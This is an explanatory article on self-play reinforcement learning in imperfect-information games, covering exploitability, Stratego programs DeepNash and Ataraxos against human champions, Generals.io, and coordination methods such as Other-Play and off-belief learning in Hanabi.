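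The agent can lose even more when the strangers have learned a different equilibrium. "Everyone always plays Heads" is also an equilibrium, and so is "everyone always plays Tails". An agent whose self-play settled on Heads loses 2 in every round against two players whose training settled on Tails, even though all three are following equilibrium policies. Schmid calls this the equilibrium selection problem. It can't arise in two-player zero-sum games because equilibrium policies there are interchangeable.

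Partners face the same problem. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If a safe pass scores 1 and a collision scores 0, an agent that learned to keep left by walking past copies of itself scores 1 every time in training, but 0 against a stranger who keeps right. In games like this, a false belief about the other player can lose the agent the entire payoff. Picking a side at random would guarantee an average of 1/2 with anybody, but self-play gives the agent no reason to do that, because keeping left scores higher with its copies.

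### Does self-play reach an equilibrium?

Even with two opposed players, the argument holds only if self-play ends at an equilibrium, and the simplest kind of self-play may not. If the caller in the betting game starts out always calling, the bettor's best response is never to bluff. The caller should then always fold, the bettor should then bluff with every weak hand, and the caller should go back to always calling. If each side keeps switching to its best response, they repeat this cycle forever. The caller's correct belief that a bet is a bluff alternates between 0 and 1/2, and whichever policy we save at the end concedes up to 1.00 a hand instead of 0.75.

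Learning programs usually take smaller steps than this, but that doesn't reliably cure the problem. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that the policies in plain self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. (A policy-gradient method adjusts a policy directly, making actions that turned out well more likely.)

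In the circle above, the bettor bluffs and the caller calls half the time on average, which is the equilibrium. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, uses this by having each player respond to the average of the opponent's past policies. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built a version with two neural networks, one that learns a best response to the other players' past behaviour and one that learns to imitate the agent's own average behaviour. In Leduc poker, its exploitability, or how much a best response wins against it, fell to 0.06. A standard learning algorithm without the averaging stayed highly exploitable, and even the average of its policies over time didn't approach an equilibrium.

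Another remedy is to discourage extreme policies. Rudolph and colleagues describe a method called magnetic mirror descent, whose update raises expected winnings, penalises distance from a reference policy (such as choosing at random), and limits how far the policy moves in one step. Ataraxos's penalty for straying from random moves is similar. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach an equilibrium in these games. However, the equilibrium is that of a "regularized" game, whose payoffs include a term like the penalty, and best-iterate convergence means that some policy along the way comes close, but not necessarily the last one.

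If the agent's caller side calls ordinary bets half the time but would fold to a tiny bet, which was never tried in self-play, it still concedes exactly the game's value, 0.75 a hand, in self-play. But a stranger who bets normally with strong hands and makes the tiny bet with weak ones wins 1.5 with the strong hands and 1 with the weak ones, an average of 1.25. The agent's policy is therefore not an equilibrium, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

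### How exploitability is defined

Real training produces approximate equilibria at best, so we need to know how far a policy falls short. Rudolph and colleagues define the exploitability of a pair of policies as

[max over π₁′ of u(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of u(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

Exploitability is what a best response to a pair of strategies wins on average if it plays half its games in each seat. It is zero when the pair is an equilibrium. For example, suppose the bettor bluffs at b = 0.1 and the caller calls half the time. No bettor can win more than 0.75 from this caller, and the best caller limits this bettor to 0.55, so the exploitability is (0.75 − 0.55)/2 = 0.10, all of it from the bettor's strategy.

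We can also measure each player's risk separately. A caller who calls with probability c gives up at most |c − ½|/2 per hand relative to the game's value, so calling 60% of the time instead of 50% risks at most 0.05 a hand. The guaranteed payoff therefore falls gradually as the policy moves away from equilibrium.

Exploitability describes the worst case, in which the opponent knows the agent's policy and has unlimited skill. Few strangers have anything close to that knowledge or skill. Exploitability can also be the same for very different players. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

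### Measurements in poker

Calculating exploitability requires working through the whole game, which is infeasible for no-limit Texas Hold'em, with around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Researchers can instead build an opponent and measure how much it wins. That amount is a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces a program called local best response. It can query the opposing program for the probability of each action with each hand, so its belief about that program's cards is always correct. Its play is otherwise crude, because it picks the bet that would be best if nobody bet again.

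Local best response won more than 3.18 big blinds a hand from each of four programs built for the annual computer poker competition, including two of the top three from 2016. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. All four programs had approximated an equilibrium of a simplified game that lumps similar hands together. Yet the top three in the competition were separated by fewer than 0.024 big blinds a hand.

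The programs' ranking by exploitability also differed from their match results. Act1 was the hardest of the four to exploit but had lost to Slumbot, which had a higher exploitability bound. A program can therefore do well against the opponents it meets and still be easy for an opponent that knows its policy to exploit.

A fifth program distinguished every hand but had worked out its policy for only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. In that restricted game, even a full best response could win only 0.09 big blinds a hand against it. The program treated any other bet as if it were one of those sizes, the same problem as in the earlier example of the tiny bet. When Lisý and Bowling let local best response choose among 56 options, it won 2.4 big blinds a hand.

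When restricted to the four options, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds a hand to the same program, even though that program was slightly exploitable. A poor result for the exploiter is therefore only weak evidence that its opponent is hard to exploit. These measurements are now dated. Lisý and Bowling thought that closely approximating equilibrium in the full game would require a substantially different approach, and DeepStack, which Schmid helped build, soon replaced a fully precomputed policy with calculation during play.

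### Opponents that learn to exploit

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb that only suits poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a network that learns to exploit one fixed agent in any two-player zero-sum game. Their exploiter also has access to the agent's policy, and it samples hidden cards from the correct belief when it searches. In small games, where they could calculate the largest possible gain, the exploiter achieved 93% of it against the poorly trained agent in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice.

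In a simplified version of Texas Hold'em, Timbers and colleagues' method won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds a hand from a player who acts at random, while local best response won 5.69. Against a player who always calls, their method won only 1.61 of a possible 2.33. In chess, it learned to beat an early version of a self-trained agent but not the later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it couldn't find a first win to learn from. If so, this is another case where failing to exploit an agent doesn't show that the agent is safe.

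### Exact measurements in 2025

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly, usually in 30 to 90 seconds, for five games with about 6 to 27 million information sets each. Leduc poker, which much earlier work relied on, has 936. One of the five is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. In the other four, players can't see each other's moves. These are versions of tic-tac-toe and of the connection game Hex on a three-by-three board.

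They then compared seven training methods over 7,000 runs. Three ordinary policy-gradient methods in self-play, including magnetic mirror descent, did best overall. More elaborate methods based on game theory, such as fictitious play, matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. This supports the claim that self-play can get close to equilibrium, and it suggests that the simple methods were underrated.

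How exploitable a self-play policy is depends partly on the training settings. The weight on randomness that worked best on average was between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular software libraries set it to 0.01 or less by default. Training with the default settings may therefore produce a policy that is much more exploitable than one trained by the same method with better settings.

The good policies were also some way from equilibrium. In these games, an exploitability of 1 means losing every game to a best response. Rudolph and colleagues' version of magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 in one form of hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one form of hidden Hex. In a game without draws, 0.20 means the best response wins 60% of the time. Methods that store a separate entry for every information set, which is feasible only in games of this size, reached about 0.001 or lower.

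These figures come from 10 million training steps, and preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving with more. Four of the five games are also fairly similar, and Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled which methods are best. They observe that in complex games, a policy with low but positive exploitability tends to beat its opponents reliably in practice. This fits the betting example, where a player who calls slightly too often or too rarely loses only slightly more, even against a perfect opponent.

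Nobody can run the exact calculation on Stratego. Timbers and colleagues' learned exploiter doesn't currently work there either, because it has to list every possible hidden state with its probability, and Stratego has far too many. Most of the evidence about a program like Ataraxos therefore has to come from matches.

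## What happened when self-trained programs met human opponents?

DeepNash, built by the AI company DeepMind, was the first self-trained Stratego program to do well against people. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it learned the game from scratch. Stratego's game tree has around 10⁵³⁵ nodes, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as Go's. DeepNash had no belief network and did not search during play. It chose its moves directly from a network trained by self-play, so any belief it had about hidden pieces was implicit.

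In April 2022, DeepNash played on Gravon, a website for Stratego, and won 42 of the 50 games that its developers counted. DeepMind (2022) announced that this put it in the all-time top three among the site's human experts. An 84% win rate seems excellent against strangers whose setups and habits had played no part in training.

Sokota and colleagues built the rival program Ataraxos, so they aren't neutral judges, but their reasons for discounting this score are good. Most players had left Gravon by then (its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25), and those who remained were far from the top. They also didn't know they were taking part in an evaluation, and may not have tried their hardest in one-off online games. Since they didn't know DeepNash was a program, they had no reason to look for mistakes that programs make.

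DeepNash's human opponents also didn't know that its policy was fixed. This matters for false beliefs in particular, because a player who happens to win with a setup that DeepNash misjudges can safely repeat it game after game. Repeating a setup against a human would be risky, since the human might have learned from the first game, so only a player who knows the policy is fixed has a reason to try it.

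DeepNash did less well at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, where it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Pim Niemeijer, who later played Ataraxos. We can't tell from the score whether DeepNash had false beliefs about how experts arrange their pieces or whether the experts simply played better. A match between DeepNash and Ataraxos might have helped, but when Sokota and colleagues proposed one, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

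### How Ataraxos is put together

Ataraxos has three networks. The setup network arranges the 40 pieces one square at a time, taking into account the pieces already placed, and the program then randomly uses either that arrangement or its mirror image. The move network plays the game. Both networks learned from the results of the same 163 million games of self-play, which started from the setup network's arrangements. The belief network was trained afterwards and has 57 million parameters, about twice as many as the other two combined.

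Ataraxos draws a new setup from its setup network for each game in a match. Before each move, it uses its belief network to make several complete guesses at the enemy army. It plays these guesses forward for up to 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides, and shifts its own choice towards the moves that turned out well. This process takes a little over a second.

Within a game, Ataraxos responds to its opponent's moves because its networks receive a record of the moves and battles so far. But its policy doesn't change between games, and the record doesn't carry over. If someone hid the Flag in the same unusual place every time, Ataraxos would be no better at predicting its location in the twentieth game than in the first.

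Sokota and colleagues estimate that training all three networks cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, which also needed about thirty times as many games. At that price, other researchers can afford to retrain the program with changes, which was impractical with DeepNash.

### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch national championships, and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He played 20 games against Ataraxos in July 2025, spread over three weeks to give him time to rest and prepare. Sokota and colleagues paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

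They also told him that the program would not adapt to him. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the public archive of the games, describes how he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next, while Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If a draw counts as half a win, it scored 85%, about the same as DeepNash on Gravon, but Ataraxos was playing the best player in the game under conditions designed to expose a fixed policy. Max Roelofs, a three-time runner-up at the world championship, says margins at the top are normally very thin because everyone has to take risks.

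Ataraxos won 15 of the 16 decisive games in its 20-game match against Niemeijer. A fair coin lands heads at least 15 times in 16 tosses with probability 17/65,536, or about 0.00026, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. Sokota and colleagues give this figure but caution that it assumes the games were independent and equally difficult, which they can't have been if Niemeijer was learning. On the same assumption, a 95% confidence interval for the share of decisive games Ataraxos would win runs from about 70% to nearly 100%. The match is therefore strong evidence that Ataraxos was better than Niemeijer, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

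At the Stratego World Championship in August 2025, anyone attending could play Ataraxos. It won 38 of the 40 games and lost 2. These games add a wider range of playing styles, although Sokota and colleagues don't say how many people played or how strong they were. Ataraxos also won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older Stratego programs. Those programs were also unfamiliar opponents, but weak ones, and Sokota and colleagues treat the scores only as a sanity check.

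### Barrage, and an opponent who had seen the setups

Barrage is a shorter version of Stratego in which each player has eight pieces. It rewards bluffing and risk-taking more than the full game does, and luck decides more of the results. Sokota and colleagues trained a separate version of Ataraxos for it and arranged four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players. The players again knew that the program would not adapt.

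| Opponent | World rank | What chose the moves | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | Move network alone | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | Move network alone | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, first series | 1 | Move network alone | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, second series | 1 | Search with the belief network | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Ataraxos played and won its first three series without its belief network, which was still training when the evaluation began. Any mistakes that network would have made about human opponents' armies could not have affected these games, though the move network's implicit beliefs could have.

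Ataraxos won 26 of the 47 decisive games in its first series against Niemeijer. If the two were evenly matched, Ataraxos would win at least that many about 28% of the time, so this series alone is weak evidence that it was the better player. The four series together, with 122 wins and 64 losses, are much stronger evidence.

By the second series, Niemeijer had played 50 games against the same setup network. Sokota and colleagues regard this as a disadvantage for Ataraxos, because he had learned something about where it puts its pieces. The program still had no information about him.

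Niemeijer still did worse. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to the search, and they may be right, but the evidence from these two series is thin. If both versions were equally strong against him, a difference this large would still appear by luck almost one time in five. The second series does show that 50 games of study were not enough for him to start winning, as one would expect against a policy close to equilibrium.

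### How far its play is from human play

The experts who noticed the program's back-corner Flags and forward Marshals also found its setups less predictably structured than human ones. Its moves reveal less about its pieces than human moves do. It is more willing than humans to accept a draw in the opening if it sees little to gain from attacking, as in its eleventh game against Niemeijer. When it is behind, it stalls and pesters its opponent, which some people find rude.

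Sokota and colleagues write that Ataraxos's self-play games are longer and end in draws more often than human games, but they give measurements only for the program. They also publish the probability of each type of piece on each square in Ataraxos's own setups, but not the corresponding numbers for humans. We therefore can't tell from these figures how wrong the program's starting beliefs about a human army are.

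Ataraxos won even though those beliefs were probably wrong. One possible reason is that it plays close enough to equilibrium that an unfamiliar setup does it little harm. Battles also reveal pieces, which corrects some false beliefs during the game.

The humans may have had false beliefs too. Niemeijer learned Stratego against people. If he thought the Flag was unlikely to be in a back corner because humans find it hard to defend there, he was wrong about Ataraxos more often than he would have been about a person. Some of the program's bluffs were ones that humans consider far too risky, so a human would tend to believe them. Players told Sokota and colleagues that the program seemed uncannily lucky, with its gambles paying off and the right pieces always in the right places. Someone who had misjudged an opponent's habits would get roughly the same impression. Because Stratego is zero-sum,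 these misjudgments helped the program as much as equally serious errors of its own would have hurt it.

It may also be better at the parts of the game where beliefs matter less. The players praised its long-term positional play and how it turned good positions into wins late in the game, when fewer pieces remain hidden. These explanations could all be true, and we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

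### How to test the belief network on human games

Sokota and colleagues don't report how accurately the belief network predicted human opponents' pieces, with or without the dropout meant to help it with humans.

The 20 games against Niemeijer are public, and testing the belief network on them would be simple in outline. At each of Ataraxos's turns, a tester would give the network the information available to the program at that point and record the probability it assigned to the actual types of Niemeijer's hidden pieces. The usual score is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, so lower is better.

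One might then compare the average loss on human games with the average loss on self-play games, and conclude that the beliefs carry over if the two are similar. This would be a mistake, as the betting example shows. The self-taught caller believes that a bet comes from a weak hand with probability 1/3. In self-play that is correct, and the average loss after a bet is

−(1/3) × ln(1/3) − (2/3) × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.64

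Against the stranger who bluffs with only one weak hand in ten, the true probability is 1/11, and the same belief has an average loss of

−(1/11) × ln(1/3) − (10/11) × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.47

The caller scores better against the stranger, even though its belief is now false, because the stranger is more predictable, with nearly every bet coming from a strong hand. The false belief still raises the caller's prediction loss to 0.47, from the 0.30 it would have with the correct belief of 1/11.

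The same thing could easily happen in Stratego, where the experts think human setups have more structure than those of Ataraxos. A fair test would compare the belief network with a network trained on human games, using the same positions. Training that second network would take a large collection of human games. Twenty games by one player are far too few, though they are enough to score a network.

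### Generals.io, where the map is hidden

In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, build armies and try to capture the enemy's general, which stays on its starting square. Players see only the squares they own and the ones next to them. A scoreboard shows roughly how much land and army the opponent has, but not where. A player can therefore send a large army into squares they can't see, find nothing there, and leave home poorly defended.

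In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid present an agent that learned Generals.io without human examples and reached first place on a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 players. Straka describes the project at greater length in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. The agent won 815 of its first thousand rated games. Against the two highest-ranked humans, who knew they were playing a program, it won 199 games and lost 70.

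Almost all the evidence for the agent's margin over elite players comes from one person. Mithraaaa, ranked second among humans, played 230 of those 269 games and lost 172. The top-ranked human, shimatetsu, played only 39 and lost 27. If shimatetsu and the agent were evenly matched, the agent would win at least 27 of 39 games about 1% of the time. The agent has since slipped to second place, as other people have built on the published code.

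Straka began training an earlier version of the agent by having a network imitate strong human players, using 16,320 of their games, which brought it to about the level of the top 150. Self-play then took it into the top 100, but it settled on a single, very aggressive style, and players who knew how to defend could beat it. After more changes to the training, it reached the top 25 but still won only about 10% of its games against the very best humans.

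The later agent trained on no human games but had about 1,800 times as much self-play experience, and it beat the earlier version in all 20 of their games. If an agent mainly needed to know how humans play in order to beat them, the earlier version should have had an advantage. Straka also changed the network and the training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human examples, but it suggests that an agent can do without them if it plays well enough in other respects.

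Straka also looked inside the trained network for signs of a belief. The network has many attention heads, which determine what parts of the input it uses at a given moment. One head concentrates on the area where the enemy general is hidden, and Straka reports that it often settles on the right place within a handful of moves. He found it by stepping through games and looking at heat maps, a much less formal method than the probes used on language models.

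He doesn't report how often this attention head is right, or whether the games he looked at were against people. Even if the head points at the general, the agent may not use this information to choose its moves. One could test that by disabling the head and seeing whether the agent stops attacking in the right direction. Counting how often the head is right in self-play games and in games against people would also give more direct evidence about false beliefs than counting wins.

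### Games with more than two players

In six-player poker, the minimax theorem no longer protects an agent from its false beliefs. Clubic nevertheless credits Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, with extending the success of poker programs from two players to six. An agent can still do well without that protection, but a good result depends on who else is at the table, so it has to be checked again when the players change.

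Sokota and colleagues tested their methods against other programs, not people, in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, faces a team of two peasants. Ataraxos played 10,000 deals against each opponent, with the programs swapping roles, and averaged 0.199 points against PerfectDou and 0.350 against DouZero. An average of zero would mean equal strength.

In these tests, one program always controlled both peasants, so each peasant's partner was a copy of itself, whose particular style of play it had learned to interpret. Only the opponents were strangers. The scores don't measure how well an Ataraxos peasant would do with a human or a PerfectDou peasant as its partner.

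### What a match can and can't show

A match tests a player's whole policy, and beliefs are only one part of it. In the betting game, two players who each call half the time get the same results on average whatever they believe about bluffs, so a million hands would not show which of them had the false belief. A match can also make a player with worse beliefs look better. Someone who knows exactly what the opponent holds may lose to a poor guesser who plays the endgame better.

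Measuring how much false beliefs hurt a program's play would require testing two versions of the program that differ only in their beliefs against the same person. One version would use beliefs learned from self-play, and the other would use beliefs fitted to that person's games. Sokota and colleagues report no such comparison, and it would be hard to carry out. If better beliefs raised Ataraxos's win rate from 85% to 90%, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level) would take nearly 700 games with each version. The person's play would change over that many games of Stratego against a program.

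The number of opponents also matters more than the number of games. Whether the program's beliefs about a stranger are false depends on who the stranger is, so we learn a lot about Niemeijer from 20 games but little about the next person. If one player in ten had a style that beat the program, a test against three players would miss all such players 73% of the time, however many games each played. Public leaderboards and championship demonstrations are more useful here because they bring in more people, although most of them are weaker than the elite.

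Top players also read the same advice and practise against each other, so their setups and bluffs are probably similar. A beginner, or an expert who deliberately played strangely, might produce positions less like those in self-play than any that Niemeijer produced. But a beginner would probably lose for other reasons, so the result wouldn't reveal what the program had misjudged.

Telling the opponent that the policy is fixed makes the test much better, but a person can still try only a few ideas in 20 games. KataGo beat strong Go players for years before an adversary trained against it found the ring weakness, and Sokota and colleagues don't report training such an adversary against Ataraxos. Niemeijer's defeat shows that one excellent player, with money at stake and three weeks to look, didn't find a reliable way to win.

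The results also provide little evidence about situations where the parties are not simply opponents. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests that the system could be adapted to help with business negotiations, among other things. A program that misreads a human's Stratego pieces can still win by playing well, but if one side in a negotiation misjudges what the other wants, both may miss a deal they would have accepted.

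## Why do self-trained partners misread one another in Hanabi and bridge?

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand except their own. The players win or lose together, so nobody benefits from a partner's false belief, whereas in Stratego an opponent does. But no minimax guarantee limits the harm such a belief can do in Hanabi.

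The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack in every colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card it plays correctly, so the maximum is 25, though some shuffles make that impossible. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

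Hints are scarce, so good players infer more from them than the stated facts. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two levels of meaning. The first is what the hint states. "These two cards are red" is true even if the partner chose the hint at random. The second comes from the partner's choice of this hint over all the others. If partners point out a colour only when the card is ready to play, "green" also means "play it", and this extra meaning is called a convention.

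Foerster and colleagues' program works out the second level with Bayes' rule. It samples hands that a player might hold and keeps those for which the teammate would have acted as it did. The resulting beliefs had 40% less uncertainty about the hidden cards than beliefs based on the bare facts. Playing with itself, the program averaged 24.17 points. But the method assumes that the players know one another's policies, as in the thought experiment with the poker referee.

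### How a hint becomes a private code

Self-play rewards an agent for communicating successfully with a copy of itself, whatever code the two use. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the leftmost card.

A code like this can start by accident. Suppose that early in training an agent plays its second card slightly more often after a red hint than after other hints. Its copy then does a little better by hinting red when the second card is playable. That makes playing the second card after a red hint more likely to help, and after a few million games the two are using a reliable signal. Another training run might link yellow to the fourth card instead.

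*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports a case in Hanabi where one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained agent took the hint to mean "play your second card".

For example, agents A and B might use such a hint with white as the fifth colour. B's first card is a red 1, which is useless because the red stack already has its 1. B's second card is the green 5, and the green stack has only reached 2. B also holds a white card. A wants B to discard the red 1, so it hints white.

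Suppose an unknown card is playable a quarter of the time at this stage, which makes the starting odds 1 to 3. In B's own training games, a partner hints white 60% of the time when the second card is playable and 1% of the time when it isn't. B therefore multiplies the odds by 60 and gets 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. But A's white hints don't depend on the second card, so the correct multiplier is 1 and the probability is still 25%.

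B plays the green 5, and the team loses a life. Since the deck has only one green 5, the team can no longer finish the green stack, and its best possible score drops from 25 to 24. The red 1 is still in B's hand and the hint token is gone. If B misreads three hints like this, and each time there is a 75% chance that the card doesn't fit, the team has a 42% chance of losing all its lives and its whole score.

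A person in A's position would probably notice that something had gone wrong and try another kind of hint. A self-trained agent has had little practice at this, because its training partner always used the same code.

### Scores with copies and with strangers

A cross-play test pairs agents from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues ran one on SAD (the Simplified Action Decoder), the self-play method that then held the record among learning programs for Hanabi. They trained 12 SAD agents, three from each of four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with their own copies, but only 2.52 when playing with one another.

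The game was the same in both tests and every agent was highly skilled, but each had learned to interpret one particular partner.

A high self-play score is therefore very weak evidence of how well an agent will play with anyone else. The two-player Hanabi version of Ataraxos, the Stratego program, averages 24.654 in self-play. This shows that copies of Ataraxos coordinate extremely well with each other, but it doesn't measure how well they would play with new partners.

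### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, both win its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine because 1 is more than 0.9. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so two strangers who each pick one match a ninth of the time and average 0.11. If both pick the tenth, they get 0.9.

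Other-Play makes self-play prefer the odd lever by scrambling the labels during training. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers, and let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the partners use policies π₁ and π₂. Plain self-play looks for the policy π with the highest J(π, π). Other-Play instead maximises

the average over all φ of J(π, φ(π))

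where φ(π) is the same policy with its labels scrambled.

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, and there are 120 ways to permute them. In each training game, each agent sees the colours shuffled in its own random way, so a card that looks white to one agent may look red to the other. If an agent tries to use its five colour hints to mean "play card 1", "play card 2" and so on, its partner decodes the right position only a fifth of the time. The code no longer helps, so the agents learn not to use it.

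Hu and colleagues tested this with and without an extra training task, in which the agent had to predict whether each of its own cards was playable, safe to discard, or not certain to be either.

| Training method | Average with own copy | Average with other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

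Other-Play made a large difference and barely lowered self-play scores. The prediction task alone made an even larger difference, perhaps because, as Hu and colleagues suggest, it encourages agents to rely on facts about the cards.

Scrambling the colours doesn't remove every code. "Any colour hint means play your fifth card" works under every permutation, and Hu and colleagues found one agent that used it. Ranks can't be scrambled, because a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game, so an agent can still give a hint of "3" any meaning. In later work, the same group found that agents trained with Other-Play consistently use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. These agents score well with one another partly because they share this convention. They averaged only 4.05 points with an agent that had learned to use colour hints for the same purpose.

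Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Hanabi's colour symmetry is easy to spot, but other games may have symmetries that nobody has noticed. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes agents that find useful relabellings themselves and then train with them. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoid symmetries altogether. They train a series of agents, each of which learns to play well with the one before it, and get competitive results by training all of them at the same time.

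Cross-play tests may also be too easy, because they usually pair runs of the same code that differ only in their random seeds, whereas two laboratories would write different code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences matter for Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game. The researchers varied details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of layers, and kept the 11 of 22 variants that played well enough with themselves. Agents averaged 4.89 points with other runs of the same variant and 4.85 with runs of a different one, so the difference in code hardly mattered. But all 11 variants used the same basic learning method, and Wolski and colleagues don't know whether the result carries over to other games.

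### Tests with people

Hu and colleagues ran a harder test, with human partners. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, without any information about either. The researchers used each deck twice, with a different person and agent each time, so that luck with the cards would affect both agents equally.

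People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, though in this test teams kept the points they had scored before losing their last life. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three, which would happen by luck about 0.4% of the time if the agents were equally good.

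The self-play agent in this test averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, far above the SAD agent's cross-play score of 2.52. It averaged only 9.15 with people. Playing well with agents from other runs of the same program is probably necessary for playing well with people, but it clearly isn't enough.

People misread one another too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a test in which players had random usernames, so nobody knew who was a program. Two programs trained partly on human games did better overall than experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi each. The experts did better when their partner was another expert, although the groups were small. Many advanced players mostly play with people they know and refine their strategies together after each game, which is a slower, more social form of self-play.

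### Off-belief learning

Other-Play removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how the agent draws inferences from other players' actions. The agent interprets all past actions as if every player had followed a fixed base policy, π₀, but plans as if everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on.

Write o for everything that a player has seen and done so far, and s for a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The agent's belief is

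B₀(s | o) = P(s | o, everyone has followed π₀ so far)

Let V₁(s) be the average score still to come if everyone follows π₁ from s onwards. The value of the player's position is then

V(o) = sum over s of B₀(s | o) × V₁(s)

and the value of taking action a is

Q(a | o) = sum over s of B₀(s | o) × [points from a in s + average of V₁(s′)]

where s′ is the history after a. The learned policy favours actions with high values:

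π₁(a | o) = exp(Q(a | o)/T) / sum over a′ of exp(Q(a′ | o)/T)

The temperature, T, controls how strongly. As T shrinks towards zero, the agent almost always picks the best action.

π₁ and V₁ depend on each other, but we can determine both by starting from the last move of the game, where only the belief and the points matter, and working backwards. This works because V₁ involves only later moves and the belief involves only π₀, which is fixed. Each step has exactly one answer, so for a given π₀ and T there is only one possible π₁. In ordinary self-play, by contrast, the right interpretation of an early hint depends on the policy that gave it, and the right hint depends on how the partner will interpret it. Many codes work equally well, and separate training runs find different ones.

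Hu and colleagues usually start with a π₀ that acts at random. A random player is as likely to hint white when the second card is playable as when it isn't, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the partner learns only which cards are white. In the earlier example, B would keep its estimate of 25% and leave the green 5 alone.

An agent that treats hints as noise still gives them, and a small example shows why. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each with probability 1/2, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns both players 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game for a reward of 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.

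In self-play, the light comes to mean "cat" in some training runs and "dog" in others. Copies of the same agent win 10 points every time, but partners from different runs win 10 half the time and lose 10 half the time, so they average zero. With off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light. But the agent assumes that later play will be sensible, so Alice can expect Bob to name the animal correctly if she removes the barrier and lets him see it. The pair wins 10 points for the correct answer and loses 5 for removing the barrier, which leaves 5 whether the partners are copies or strangers.

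If Alice instead treated Bob's future moves as random too, she would expect an average of (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.17 from his three options. That isn't worth giving up 5, so she would take the 1 and end the game. An agent at the first level of a hierarchy of best responses that starts from a random player acts this way.

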